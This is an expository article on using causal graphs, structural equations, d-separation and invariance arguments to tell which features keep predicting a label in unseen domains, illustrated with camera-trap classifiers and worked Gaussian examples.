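# How causal graphs identify features that keep predicting in new domains

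## What do causal graphs, structural equations and the Markov property say about data?

Domain generalization means training a predictor in some settings and then using it in a setting that supplied no training data. Such predictors often fail because they learned to rely on features whose link to the right answer held only in the training settings. Causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to their effects, can be used to work out which features should keep predicting in new settings.

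Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras (camera traps) in the wild and train classifiers to name the animals in the pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) took 20 cameras from the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. They tested it on pictures from other days at the same ten sites, then on pictures from nine new sites. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, attributes the gap largely to models learning to exploit the background, which a fixed camera photographs over and over. If coyotes mostly walk past one camera, for example, a model can use the hillside behind them to predict "coyote",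 but that clue stops working when the camera is moved.

Background is probably only part of the problem. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, still more than twice as high at new sites. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites. The CounterAnimal dataset, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, gives more direct evidence that background matters. CLIP models, which match images to text, lose accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. Even a large specialist model performs unevenly across sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision model trained on biological data, at 546 camera traps. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps and was between 50% and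 80% at another 162.

### The task and the usual method

A domain, also called an environment, is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one camera site, one hospital or one year. We write Pᵉ(X, Y) for the joint distribution of the input X and the label Y in domain e. A single camera can supply several domains, since Jeon and colleagues found that backgrounds and animal populations at a fixed site shift from one period to the next.

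*Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form of the domain generalization task, which is to use several training domains to find a function f with small expected loss in test domains outside that set. The learner has no data from the test domains, not even unlabelled images. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) distinguishes this from domain adaptation, where some target data are available and a method can adjust to them.

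The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the n training examples and picks the f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the label is yᵢ. Any clue that lowers this average is worth using, whether it is the shape of the animal's ears or the hillside behind it. The causal approach uses assumptions about how the data were generated to distinguish between these two kinds of clue, which the formula treats alike.

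### Structural equations and the graph they define

A structural equation model (SEM), also known as a structural causal model, has one equation per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Take weather stations, with altitude A in kilometres, mean temperature T in degrees Celsius and yearly days of snow cover S. The numbers are invented:

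A := N_A

T := 15 − 6A + N_T

S := 80 − 5T + N_S

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Solving the second line for A would be mathematically correct but would misrepresent the physics, since warming a station does not lower it. Each such equation is a mechanism, and so is the conditional distribution it generates, such as p(T | A) for the second line. Salaudeen and Koyejo add the noise to a function of the causes, as here, while more general versions let the noise enter the function in any way.

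The graph has an arrow from every variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, which gives A → T → S. This is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The variables with arrows into T are its parents, and the variables that T affects, directly or through other variables, are its descendants.

Most of the content of a graph lies in the arrows that it lacks. By the rules of probability alone, any three variables satisfy

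p(A, T, S) = p(A) p(T | A) p(S | A, T).

The graph has no arrow from A to S, so the last term loses its A:

p(A, T, S) = p(A) p(T | A) p(S | T).

In general, the joint distribution of a DAG's variables is a product with one term per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. Conditioning only on parents is a substantive assumption, and it is doubtful here because mountains also get more rain and snow than plains do. The product also requires the noise terms to be independent. If distance from the sea affects both temperature and snowfall, their noise terms N_T and N_S are dependent, and the product is wrong unless distance from the sea is added to the graph as a node.

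One could equally well write the first two terms as p(T) p(A | T). Both versions describe the same data, but *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses this pair of variables to show that p(T | A) carries over from one country to another and p(A | T) does not. Suppose that altitudes average 0.5 km in a low country and 1.5 km in a high one, each with a normal spread of 0.5 km, and that N_T is normal with a spread of 3 degrees. A station at 1 km has an expected temperature of 9 degrees in either country, because the atmosphere works the same way in both. But if a station's temperature is 9 degrees, the best guess at its altitude is 0.75 km in the low country and 1.25 km in the high one.

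### Interventions

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. The textbook kind fixes a variable at a value. The intervention do(T = 5) replaces the equation for T with T := 5, which also removes the arrow from A to T. Soft interventions, as *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) defines them, replace the mechanism with a different function. For example, if a growing city added two degrees to the temperature at its stations, the equation would become T := 17 − 6A + N_T.

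*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) defines an intervention more generally, as replacing the term p(variable | parents) for each variable in a chosen set while keeping the graph and all the other terms. Moving from the low country to the high one replaces only p(A). In this broad sense, any difference between two domains that share a graph counts as an intervention, even if no experimenter caused it.

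*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) credits Judea Pearl's discussion of autonomy for the idea that a causal mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on other mechanisms. The paper adds the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal terms. Both are assumptions about the world, and an analyst can easily misapply them by leaving a variable out of the graph. In the weather example, p(T | A) differs greatly between Norway and Kenya because latitude affects temperature and the graph omits latitude.

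### The Markov property and d-separation

The Markov property says that each variable in the graph is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*). A statistician can check these independences in data. For the weather stations, S is independent of A given T, written S ⊥ A | T. Among stations with the same temperature, knowing the altitude does not improve a forecast of snow days.

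Larger graphs have many such independences, which we can find using d-separation. We trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether information can pass along it. This depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in between.

In a chain, A → T → S, the two ends are dependent, and conditioning on the middle variable (holding it at a known value) blocks the path between them. A fork behaves the same way. For example, habitat may affect both the species that walks past a camera and the scenery in the picture (species ← habitat → scenery). Species and scenery then correlate across pictures from different habitats, though neither affects the other, and the correlation disappears within any one habitat.

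The rule is reversed for a collider, a variable where two arrows meet head to head, because the path is blocked until we condition on that variable. Beery and colleagues note that wind as well as animals can trigger camera traps, which gives the collider animal → camera fires ← wind. Suppose an animal passes in 10% of one-minute intervals, a strong gust independently blows in 10%, and the camera fires whenever either occurs. Of 1,000 intervals, about 10 will have both, 90 only an animal, 90 only a gust and 810 neither. Across all 1,000 intervals, the chance of an animal is 10% with or without a gust. But the archive holds only the 190 intervals in which the camera fired, and there an animal appears in 10 of the 100 windy pictures and all 90 of the calm ones. Conditioning on the common effect has made two independent causes strongly dependent. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider,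 such as a drained camera battery, can create a weaker dependence.

A set of variables C blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C. If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and the Markov property implies that they are independent given C.

Data cannot always show which graph is right. Averin and colleagues point out that the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply exactly one independence, X ⊥ Y | Z, so no test of independence on passively collected data can choose between them. Only the collider, X → Z ← Y, implies a different independence. The choice of graph matters when removing a misleading correlation. A feature can correlate with the label without causing it because the two share a hidden common cause, or because the analysis has conditioned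 on their common effect. In the graphs Qin and colleagues use to compare these explanations, adjusting for the feature removes the bias in the second case but opens a new biasing path in the first.

### Faithfulness

The Markov property runs from graph to data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It can fail when two paths cancel. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills affect the risk of thrombosis directly. They also make pregnancy less likely, and pregnancy is itself a cause of thrombosis. Write X for taking the pill, G for pregnancy and R for thrombosis risk, with positive constants a, b and c:

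G := −aX + N_G

R := bG + cX + N_R

Substituting the first line into the second gives R = (c − ab)X + bN_G + N_R. If c happens to equal ab, X drops out, and the pill and thrombosis are independent even though the graph has two causal paths from the pill to thrombosis. The data would not reveal this cancellation, because X and R would be independent overall and dependent given G, as in the collider X → G ← R. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would therefore conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

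The usual defence is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence, since such cases have zero volume in the space of possible coefficients (*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, 2026). This is correct for exact cancellation, but a small study cannot distinguish c − ab = 0 from c − ab = 0.01. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore discusses a stricter condition, in which every pair of variables that the graph connects must have a correlation above some threshold λ. Models that violate this condition do take up volume, so the zero-volume argument is much weaker in practice.

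If we already have the right graph, the Markov property is enough to argue that a relation will stay stable, without assuming faithfulness. Faithfulness becomes important when we infer the graph from independences in a sample.

### The domain as a node

So far a change of country has been something that happens to the graph from outside. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, bring it inside. They pool the data from all domains, add a column that records where each row came from, and treat that column as one more variable with its own node. An equation can then take e as an input, just as it takes any other cause:

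T := f₁(A, N_T) if e = 1, and T := f₂(A, N_T) if e = 2.

If there is an arrow from e to T, the mechanism of T may change between domains; otherwise, the same equation for T applies in all of them.

For the low and the high country the graph is e → A → T → S. The only path from e to T runs through A, so conditioning on A blocks it, and T ⊥ e | A. This means that stations at the same altitude have the same distribution of temperatures in both countries. An arrow joins e directly to A, so conditioning on T does not separate them, and p(A | T) can differ between the countries, as the guesses of 0.75 km and 1.25 km did. For Norway and Kenya the graph needs another arrow, e → T, so it no longer guarantees that p(T | A) is the same in both countries. The graph expresses stability across domains as a conditional independence, and the argument for predicting a label from its own causes uses it in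 that form.

Nodes of this kind have long been used under other names, including Pearl's "force variables" and Bareinboim and Pearl's "selection variables". Accounts differ on whether e is really random. Mooij and colleagues treat it as random, setting each domain's probability to its share of the pooled sample, and argue that under reasonable assumptions the conclusions do not depend on those shares. The variable e can stand for the laboratory, the time of day or the patients' age group, as well as for something a person did.

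Analysts usually also assume that no variable in the system causes e. Mooij and colleagues find this easy to justify when e is age or gender, and harder when e records a treatment that a doctor chose after examining the patient. It can also be hard to justify when e records the hospital. If the sickest patients go to one specialist centre, severity affects which domain a patient belongs to, so the graph has an arrow from severity to e.

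The data allow a test of T ⊥ e | A only in the two countries they come from. For a third country with no stations in the sample, the missing arrow from e to T is an assumption that has to be justified by knowledge of climate.

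## Why does a preserved label mechanism give a predictor that survives shifts?

To predict a label from some features, a model needs to learn only the conditional distribution of the label given those features. If this distribution is the same in two domains, the best function of those features in the first domain is also the best in the second, whatever else has changed. According to the causal argument, the distribution stays the same when the features are the direct causes of the label.

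Consider a graph with one cause and one effect of the label Y:

e → Z_dg → Y → Z_spu ← e

A domain-general feature, Z_dg, has the same relation to the label Y in every distribution that the graph allows. A spurious feature, Z_spu, correlates with Y, but the relation can change between domains. The subscripts follow Salaudeen and Koyejo. For example, Y could be a region's wheat harvest, Z_dg its rainfall, Z_spu the local price of wheat and the domain e the year. Rainfall differs between years, and so do the tariffs that affect the price. A low price usually indicates a good harvest, but in a year when the government drops its tariffs, cheap imports can also lower the price.

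### Deriving the invariance

Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, write the joint distribution of each domain as the usual product, with a domain index on the terms that interventions have changed and none on the others. Suppose that interventions can change every mechanism except that of Y. Then

Pᵉ(Z_dg, Y, Z_spu) = Pᵉ(Z_dg) · P(Y | Z_dg) · Pᵉ(Z_spu | Y).

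To find the distribution of Y given Z_dg, we first sum both sides over all values of Z_spu. The last term is a probability distribution over Z_spu, so it sums to one and drops out:

Pᵉ(Z_dg, Y) = Pᵉ(Z_dg) · P(Y | Z_dg).

Dividing by Pᵉ(Z_dg) gives Pᵉ(Y | Z_dg) = P(Y | Z_dg). The right-hand side does not depend on e, so the conditional is the same in every domain.

The Markov property, that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, yields the same result for a graph of any size. No arrow runs from e to Y, so e is not a parent of Y. Nothing in the system causes e, so e is not a descendant of Y either. Y is therefore independent of e given Y's parents, which in this graph means Y ⊥ e | Z_dg. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves a version of this for linear systems.

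The result holds only if the predictor uses all of the direct causes, and an indirect cause cannot replace a direct one. In the weather-station example, altitude affects snow cover only through temperature, and the expected number of snow days at 1 km is 35. If a growing city warms its stations by two degrees, that number falls to 25, so a predictor based on altitude overestimates by ten days. A predictor based on temperature is still right, because the city has not changed how snow responds to temperature.

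Invariance also doesn't guarantee constant accuracy. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that if the noise in Y is additive and independent of the causes, the squared error of the best predictor from the causes equals the variance of that noise in every domain. Without additive noise, the error can change with the distribution of the causes. For example, if harvests are harder to predict in wet years, a run of wet years will raise the error, even though no other function of rainfall would do better.

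### Independent causal mechanisms

The derivation assumes that the differences between domains do not change the mechanism of the label Y. This is a special case of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2022) divides into two claims: changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The derivation uses only the first claim, and only for the mechanism of Y.

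The first claim is the autonomy that Pearl discusses, and it is much older than machine learning. Peters and colleagues trace it to economics, citing Haavelmo's 1944 monograph, and to later writing on "modularity". Its statistical use for prediction came later. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) give the intuition that a causal mechanism, such as the one that produces temperature given altitude, is a property of the physical world and so does not depend on what we feed into it.

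As with the weather stations, training data cannot test this assumption for a new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and they doubt that anyone can say anything useful about domain generalization without some assumption of this type. Their doubt is reasonable, because without one a test domain could reverse every label.

### Why adding an effect of the label breaks it

The invariant predictor ignores Z_spu, even though Z_spu carries real information about Y, because Z_spu is a collider in the path Y → Z_spu ← e. A predictor that uses Z_spu conditions on it, which opens the path. Once we know the price of wheat, knowing the year also helps us predict the harvest, because a low price is stronger evidence of a good harvest in a year without imports than in a year with them.

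Bayes' rule gives the same result in symbols:

Pᵉ(Y | Z_dg, Z_spu) ∝ P(Y | Z_dg) · Pᵉ(Z_spu | Y).

The first factor is the same in every domain, but the second varies, so the best way to combine the two features varies too. A predictor that has learned one combination still applies it in domains where that combination is wrong.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show the contrast with two pairs of genes from a gene-deletion data set. In each pair, the activity of a predictor gene correlates strongly with that of a target gene. They classify one predictor gene as a cause of its target and the other as a non-cause, meaning that it is an effect of its target or shares a common cause with it. When experimenters intervened on the causal gene, its target's activity changed too, and a line fitted to the other data still predicted well. When they intervened on the non-causal gene, its target's activity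 did not change, and the line predicted badly. These two hand-picked pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

### A worked example

Salaudeen and Koyejo use a small Gaussian system in which we can calculate everything exactly:

Z_dg := N(0, s²)

Y := Z_dg + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 0.25²)

Z_spu := Y + η, with η ~ N(0, s²)

Here N(0, s²) is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, which is 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. The same s sets both the spread of Z_dg and the noise on Z_spu, so these two mechanisms change together and each gives information about the other. This violates the second claim of the independence principle, but it does no harm because the equation for Y never changes.

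Take a linear predictor aZ_dg + bZ_spu. Substituting the equations into Y − aZ_dg − bZ_spu gives an error of

(1 − a − b)Z_dg + (1 − b)ε − bη.

The three random terms are independent, so the mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)²s² + (1 − b)²(0.0625) + b²t²,

where 0.0625 is 0.25² and t is the standard deviation of η. In the training domains t equals s, but we will later change it separately.

The first term is zero when the weights sum to one, so the best choice has a = 1 − b. Minimizing the rest gives b = 0.0625/(0.0625 + s²). When s = 0.1, the best weights on (Z_dg, Z_spu) are about (0.14, 0.86). When s = 0.2, the spurious feature is noisier and the best weights are about (0.39, 0.61). The weights differ because the collider makes them depend on e. By contrast, the best predictor from Z_dg alone has a weight of 1 in both domains.

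Ordinary training pools the data. With equally many examples from each domain, the average of t² is 0.025 and the best pooled weights are about (0.29, 0.71). Empirical risk minimization found the same weights on simulated data. The pooled predictor's average squared error on the training domains is about 0.018, compared with 0.0625 for Z_dg alone, so anyone comparing the two on held-out data from those domains would choose the pooled one.

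If only the noise on Z_spu changes, putting the pooled weights into the formula gives a squared error of 0.0051 + 0.51t². The error of the predictor that uses only Z_dg stays at 0.0625. The two errors are equal when t² = 0.1125, or t ≈ 0.335.

| Noise on Z_spu (t) | Pooled predictor | Z_dg alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 0.010 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.026 | 0.0625 |
| 0.335 (break-even) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
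| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.0625 |
| 1.0 | 0.515 | 0.0625 |

The noise can therefore rise about two thirds above its level in the noisier training domain before using the spurious feature does more harm than good. Beyond that, the harm grows quickly, and at t = 1 the pooled predictor's error is more than eight times that of the causal one. Whether to drop Z_spu thus depends on how large a shift one expects, which the graph does not specify.

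Extra noise is a fairly mild change. If the link reverses, so that Z_spu := −Y + η, the pooled predictor's squared error is about 0.21 even with s = t = 0.1, the values from the quieter training domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar reversal and compares a model fit to a causal feature with one fit to all features. The model with all features predicts better when the link between the non-causal features and the label is as in training, and worse when the link's sign flips. However, the simulation puts the non-causal features on the right-hand side of the equation for the label. Read as a structural equation, this would make them causes of the label, and the flip would change the label's own mechanism. The simulation is therefore a poor model of a preserved label mechanism, although it shows well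 how a reversed correlation increases error.

### The worst-case argument

If nobody knows how large the shift will be, we can judge each predictor by its largest error over all the domains that could occur. A predictor is minimax optimal if no other predictor has a smaller largest error. This pessimistic standard suits cases where people gain from changing the features. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets premiums using a car's number of safety features and its colour, both of which correlate with claims. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, while choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

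If interventions can set s and t to any values, the minimax linear predictor for the Gaussian system follows from the error formula. If b is not zero, the term b²t² grows without limit as t grows. If b is zero, the term (1 − a)²s² grows without limit as s grows, unless a = 1. So only the linear predictor with weights (1, 0) has a bounded worst-case error, and its error is always 0.0625.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a more general result for squared error that also covers nonlinear predictors. For any predictor f that uses both features and any domain Q, shuffling the Z_spu column of Q gives a second domain, in which each example keeps its own Z_dg and Y but gets another example's Z_spu. The relation between Z_dg and Y is unchanged, so the shuffled domain could also occur. Z_spu carries no information about Y there, so f can do no better than the causal predictor E[Y | Z_dg], the mean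 of Y given Z_dg. The causal predictor ignores Z_spu, so its error is the same in both domains. The error of f in the shuffled domain is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's error in Q. Since this holds for every Q, f cannot have a smaller worst-case error. In the Gaussian system with s = 0.1, shuffling raises the pooled predictor's squared error from 0.010 to about 0.110.

This proof requires the shuffled domain to be possible. Kühne and colleagues ask when the conclusion holds for a fixed family of interventions on a given graph. Suppose that e points to every direct effect of Y, and that for every domain there is another in which independent noise replaces all of those effects and nothing else changes. Then their theorem implies that no function of all the features has a smaller worst-case error than the best predictor from the direct causes. If e cannot disturb some effects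 of Y, the best set also includes these stable effects. They also show that the interventions need only come arbitrarily close to destroying the effects' information about Y, as happens in the Gaussian system when t grows without limit.

The condition matters because a bound on the interventions changes the answer. If we knew that t could never exceed 1 and that nothing else about Z_spu could change, the weights with the smallest worst-case error would be about (0.94, 0.06), with an error of 0.059 at t = 1, slightly below 0.0625. A small weight on the spurious feature is therefore safe if the shift has a known limit, although the gain is small when that limit is large.

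The gain is large in this medical version of a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues. A patient is ill with probability one half, and a clinic tests the patient with one of two instruments. The first is always right, and the second is wrong 10% of the time. The patient's illness affects which instrument the clinic uses, and clinics differ in how they choose. The graph contains no causes of illness, so the causal predictor gives everyone a probability of one half, for a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the reading and the instrument has an error of at most 0.09 in every clinic. The relation between these inputs and illness is not invariant, but relying on the readings is safe because they are never less accurate than those of the second instrument.

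Minimax optimality also does not guarantee the best predictions in any particular new domain, as *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) notes of its invariant predictor, which minimizes the worst-case squared error. Some evidence also favors the causal predictor on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a system in which Z_spu equals γY plus noise, with a new random γ in each domain. If γ averages zero, the causal predictor is at least as good as pooling on average over new domains. If γ has a nonzero average, so that the spurious link usually points the same way, the causal predictor is guaranteed to do better than pooling on average only if γ varies enough between domains.

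### What the argument needs

Using only the label's causes protects against changes to other mechanisms but not to the label's own, so the domain must have no direct effect on the label. Suppose that in a new domain the equation becomes Y := Z_dg + 0.5 + ε, perhaps because a hospital has started to score the same symptoms more severely. The squared error of the causal predictor rises from 0.0625 to 0.3125. The pooled predictor's error is only about 0.03 when t = 0.1, because Z_spu is an effect of Y and changes with it.

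Whether this condition holds is often debatable. Peters and colleagues use data on 4,739 American school pupils to predict who will earn a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two domains by whether they live more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college, and assume that this distance does not directly affect who earns a degree. But a pupil who can live at home while studying saves on rent, which could affect the outcome even among pupils with the same grades and family income. The graph would then need an arrow from e to Y.

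The argument also fails if a hidden cause of the label varies between domains. The distribution of Y given its observed causes can then change even if the equation for Y is the same everywhere. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the example of people answering moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who might suffer permanent harm. The answer depends on the question and on the respondent's moral values, which the data do not record. As an invented illustration, suppose that 80% of people who judge acts by their outcomes would go ahead, compared with 20% of people who follow strict rules. If people who judge by outcomes make up 70% of one survey panel and the rest follow strict rules, 62% of answers will be "go ahead". If they make up 30% of another panel, the figure will be 38%. Each person answers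 by the same mechanism in both panels, but a predictor that uses only the question gives the same probability for both, so it will be wrong in at least one.

A hidden cause can do damage even if its own distribution never changes. Let H be hidden, with variance 0.01, and let it affect both the observed cause and the label:

Z_dg := H + N(0, s²)

Y := Z_dg + H + ε

The best weight on Z_dg is 1.5 when s = 0.1 and 1.2 when s = 0.2, so the direct cause now has the same problem as the effect did earlier. Z_dg is a collider on the path e → Z_dg ← H → Y, and conditioning on it opens the path. Peters and colleagues give conditions under which hidden causes of Y are harmless and behave like extra noise in Y. No intervention may act on the hidden causes or on their own causes, and no open path may connect them to the observed causes. These conditions are demanding, and Machlanski and colleagues note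 that in practice analysts can rarely claim to have observed every cause of the target.

Finally, the test values have to lie within the range where the model learned the function. In the two training domains, nearly all values of Z_dg lie between −0.6 and 0.6. Suppose the true mechanism is Y := sin(Z_dg) + ε. Over that range, the sine curve stays within 0.04 of the line Y = Z_dg, a difference that is hard to see against noise of 0.25. A model that learned Y ≈ Z_dg would predict 3 for a case with Z_dg = 3, where the correct expected value is 0.14. The model fails even though the mechanism has not changed, because the training data did not show the curve's shape near 3. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem in their main theorem by assuming that the relation is linear, which justifies extrapolation only if the assumption is true.

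Sparse data can cause a milder version of this problem inside the range. Kühne and colleagues simulated an opponent who changes some features to increase the predictor's error. In a linear system where they calculated the predictors exactly, the causal predictor's error stayed constant however strong the changes were, while the error of a predictor using all variables rose sharply. In a nonlinear system where they had to estimate the predictors from data, the causal predictor's error also rose slightly, because the opponent could push cases towards regions where the fitted function was inaccurate. This rise shrank as the training sample grew, but the predictor using all variables remained unstable.

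## Which graphs create spurious features, and what is domain-general in each?

In the wheat example, rainfall causes the harvest and the harvest affects the price. Other prediction tasks have different graphs. A doctor predicts a disease from symptoms that it causes, and a camera-trap classifier receives pixels that nobody has sorted into causes and effects. The graph determines which features keep their link to the label, so we have to repeat the d-separation argument for each graph.

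Salaudeen and Koyejo list the graphs that fit a common set-up. The input X, such as a picture, comes from two hidden features through X := Γ(Z_dg, Z_spu). The function Γ is invertible, so anyone who knew it could recover both features from X. Both features correlate with the label Y, and the domain e has no direct effect on Y. The graphs that meet these conditions fall into three groups according to the independences they imply.

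Both features have arrows into X, which makes X a collider between them. Paths through X stay blocked in all the derivations below, because we never condition on X itself.

### The causal graph

Graph (a) is the wheat graph, e → Z_dg → Y → Z_spu ← e. With constants α and β, a one-dimensional version is

Z_dg := N_dgᵉ

Y := αZ_dg + N_Y

Z_spu := βY + N_spuᵉ

The superscript e marks noise whose distribution may change between domains.

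Besides Y ⊥ e | Z_dg, this graph implies Z_dg ⊥ Z_spu | {Y, e}. Apart from the path through X, two paths connect the features: the chain Z_dg → Y → Z_spu and the fork Z_dg ← e → Z_spu. Conditioning on Y blocks the chain, and conditioning on e blocks the fork. Among regions with the same harvest in the same year, knowing the rainfall does not help predict the price. Salaudeen and Koyejo call this condition target conditioned representation independence (TCRI) and build a learning method on it.

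Salaudeen and Koyejo illustrate graph (a) with the spread of a disease. Vaccination rates affect the spread, the spread affects how many people cough, and coughing also varies with the season, which is the domain. The example is imperfect because the season probably also has an arrow to the spread, which is the label. Respiratory infections spread more easily in winter, when people spend more time indoors.

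### The anticausal graph

In graph (b) the label causes both features, Z_dg ← Y → Z_spu ← e:

Y := N_Y

Z_dg := αY + N_dg

Z_spu := βY + N_spuᵉ

Suppose Y is whether a patient has flu, Z_dg is a swab test result, Z_spu is whether the patient has a cough, and e is the month. Flu causes both the positive test and the cough, but in spring hay fever makes people without flu cough too.

The two features are connected only through a fork at Y, so Z_dg ⊥ Z_spu | Y. Conditioning on e as well opens no path between them, so TCRI holds here too. The only path from e to Y or to Z_dg runs through the collider Z_spu, which blocks it. Therefore Z_dg ⊥ e and Y ⊥ e | Z_dg, so the probability of flu given a positive swab is the same in every month.

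The swab result is domain-general even though it does not cause flu. If a nurse mixed up two samples, the results would change but the patients' health would not. The link between the result and flu is stable from month to month because the month changes neither how common flu is nor how flu produces a positive test.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's equation for this graph conflicts with these independences. In both the preprint and the published version, it has a domain superscript on the noise in Z_dg, which amounts to adding an arrow e → Z_dg. Z_dg would then be a collider between Y and e, and conditioning on it would make them dependent. For example, if Y has variance 1 and α = 1, the best weight for predicting Y from Z_dg is 0.8 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1. The equations above omit the superscript, which is probably a misprint because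 the paper's appendix rules out this arrow.

### A stable effect needs a stable label frequency

Graph (b) has no arrow from e to Y, and Y has no other causes in the graph, so the frequency of each label has to be the same in every domain. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

P(Y | Z_dg) = P(Z_dg | Y) P(Y) / P(Z_dg)

The causal mechanism determines only the first factor on the right, so if P(Y) changes, the left-hand side changes even though the mechanism is the same.

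A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If 500 of the 1,000 people tested are ill, it will be positive for 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 90%. If only 100 are ill, it will be positive for 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, and the chance falls to 50%. If 10 are ill, the chance is about 8%. A model that learned the 90% figure in a specialist clinic would greatly overestimate the chance of disease in general screening.

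A positive result still multiplies the odds of disease by nine at any prevalence, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the prediction. The new prevalence cannot be estimated from the training data.

Graph (a) has no such requirement. A dry year lowers the average harvest, but the prediction from rainfall is still right because the change in Y came through Z_dg. The requirement applies only to stable effects, and it is hard to meet. Flu is much rarer in summer than in winter, so the swab example violates this requirement once we account for the month. Camera-trap data often violate it too, because animal populations change.

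### The fully informative graph

In graph (c), Z_dg causes both the label and the spurious feature, so the arrows are Y ← Z_dg → Z_spu ← e:

Z_dg := N_dg

Y := αZ_dg + N_Y

Z_spu := βZ_dg + N_spuᵉ

Salaudeen and Koyejo give the example of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. Illness severity affects both the chance of readmission and the length of the first stay. The hospital is the domain, and hospitals may differ in how long they keep patients with the same illness.

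Conditioning on severity blocks the fork, so Y ⊥ Z_spu | Z_dg. Once we know how ill a patient was, also knowing the length of stay doesn't help us predict readmission. The graph is therefore called fully informative, a term from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). In graphs (a) and (b), by contrast, Z_spu contains information about Y that Z_dg lacks. TCRI fails in graph (c) because an arrow joins Z_dg directly to Z_spu, so no conditioning can make them independent.

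Here too, the printed equation and the text are inconsistent. Salaudeen and Koyejo list Z_dg ⊥ e among the independences but draw Z_dg from a distribution that depends on the domain. This time the inconsistency is harmless. If some hospitals receive sicker patients, the graph gains the arrow e → Z_dg, but the relation between Z_dg and Y stays the same, as in graph (a).

| | (a) Causal | (b) Anticausal | (c) Fully informative |
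|---|---|---|---|
| Z_dg is | a cause of Y | an effect of Y | a cause of Y |
| Y ⊥ e given Z_dg | yes | yes, if P(Y) is fixed | yes |
| Z_dg ⊥ Z_spu given Y and e (TCRI) | yes | yes | no |
| Z_spu adds information about Y | yes | yes | no |

### When ordinary training is enough

Since Z_spu adds nothing in graph (c), empirical risk minimization (ERM) has less reason to use it. We can check this by changing one line of the earlier Gaussian system, so that Z_spu := Z_dg + η. The error of a linear predictor aZ_dg + bZ_spu becomes

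(1 − a − b)Z_dg + ε − bη,

and its mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)²s² + 0.0625 + b²t².

The minimum is at a = 1 and b = 0 for any s and t, so pooling the domains gives the domain-general predictor. When Z_spu was an effect of Y, the pooled weights were (0.29, 0.71).

Classification is harder because many classifiers can tie for the lowest training error. Ahuja and colleagues study a label that depends on which side of a dividing line (or hyperplane) Z_dg falls, and noise flips that label with a fixed probability q < ½. They assume that both features are bounded in training and that there is a gap between the classes, so |w · Z_dg| is always at least some c > 0, where w is the vector of weights that defines the line.

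Because Z_spu is bounded, we can give the spurious feature a weight γ small enough that γ · Z_spu never exceeds c/2 in size. Adding this term to a score at least c away from zero cannot change the score's sign. The new classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the correct one on all the training data. Its error is also q, the lowest possible, so ERM can return either classifier.

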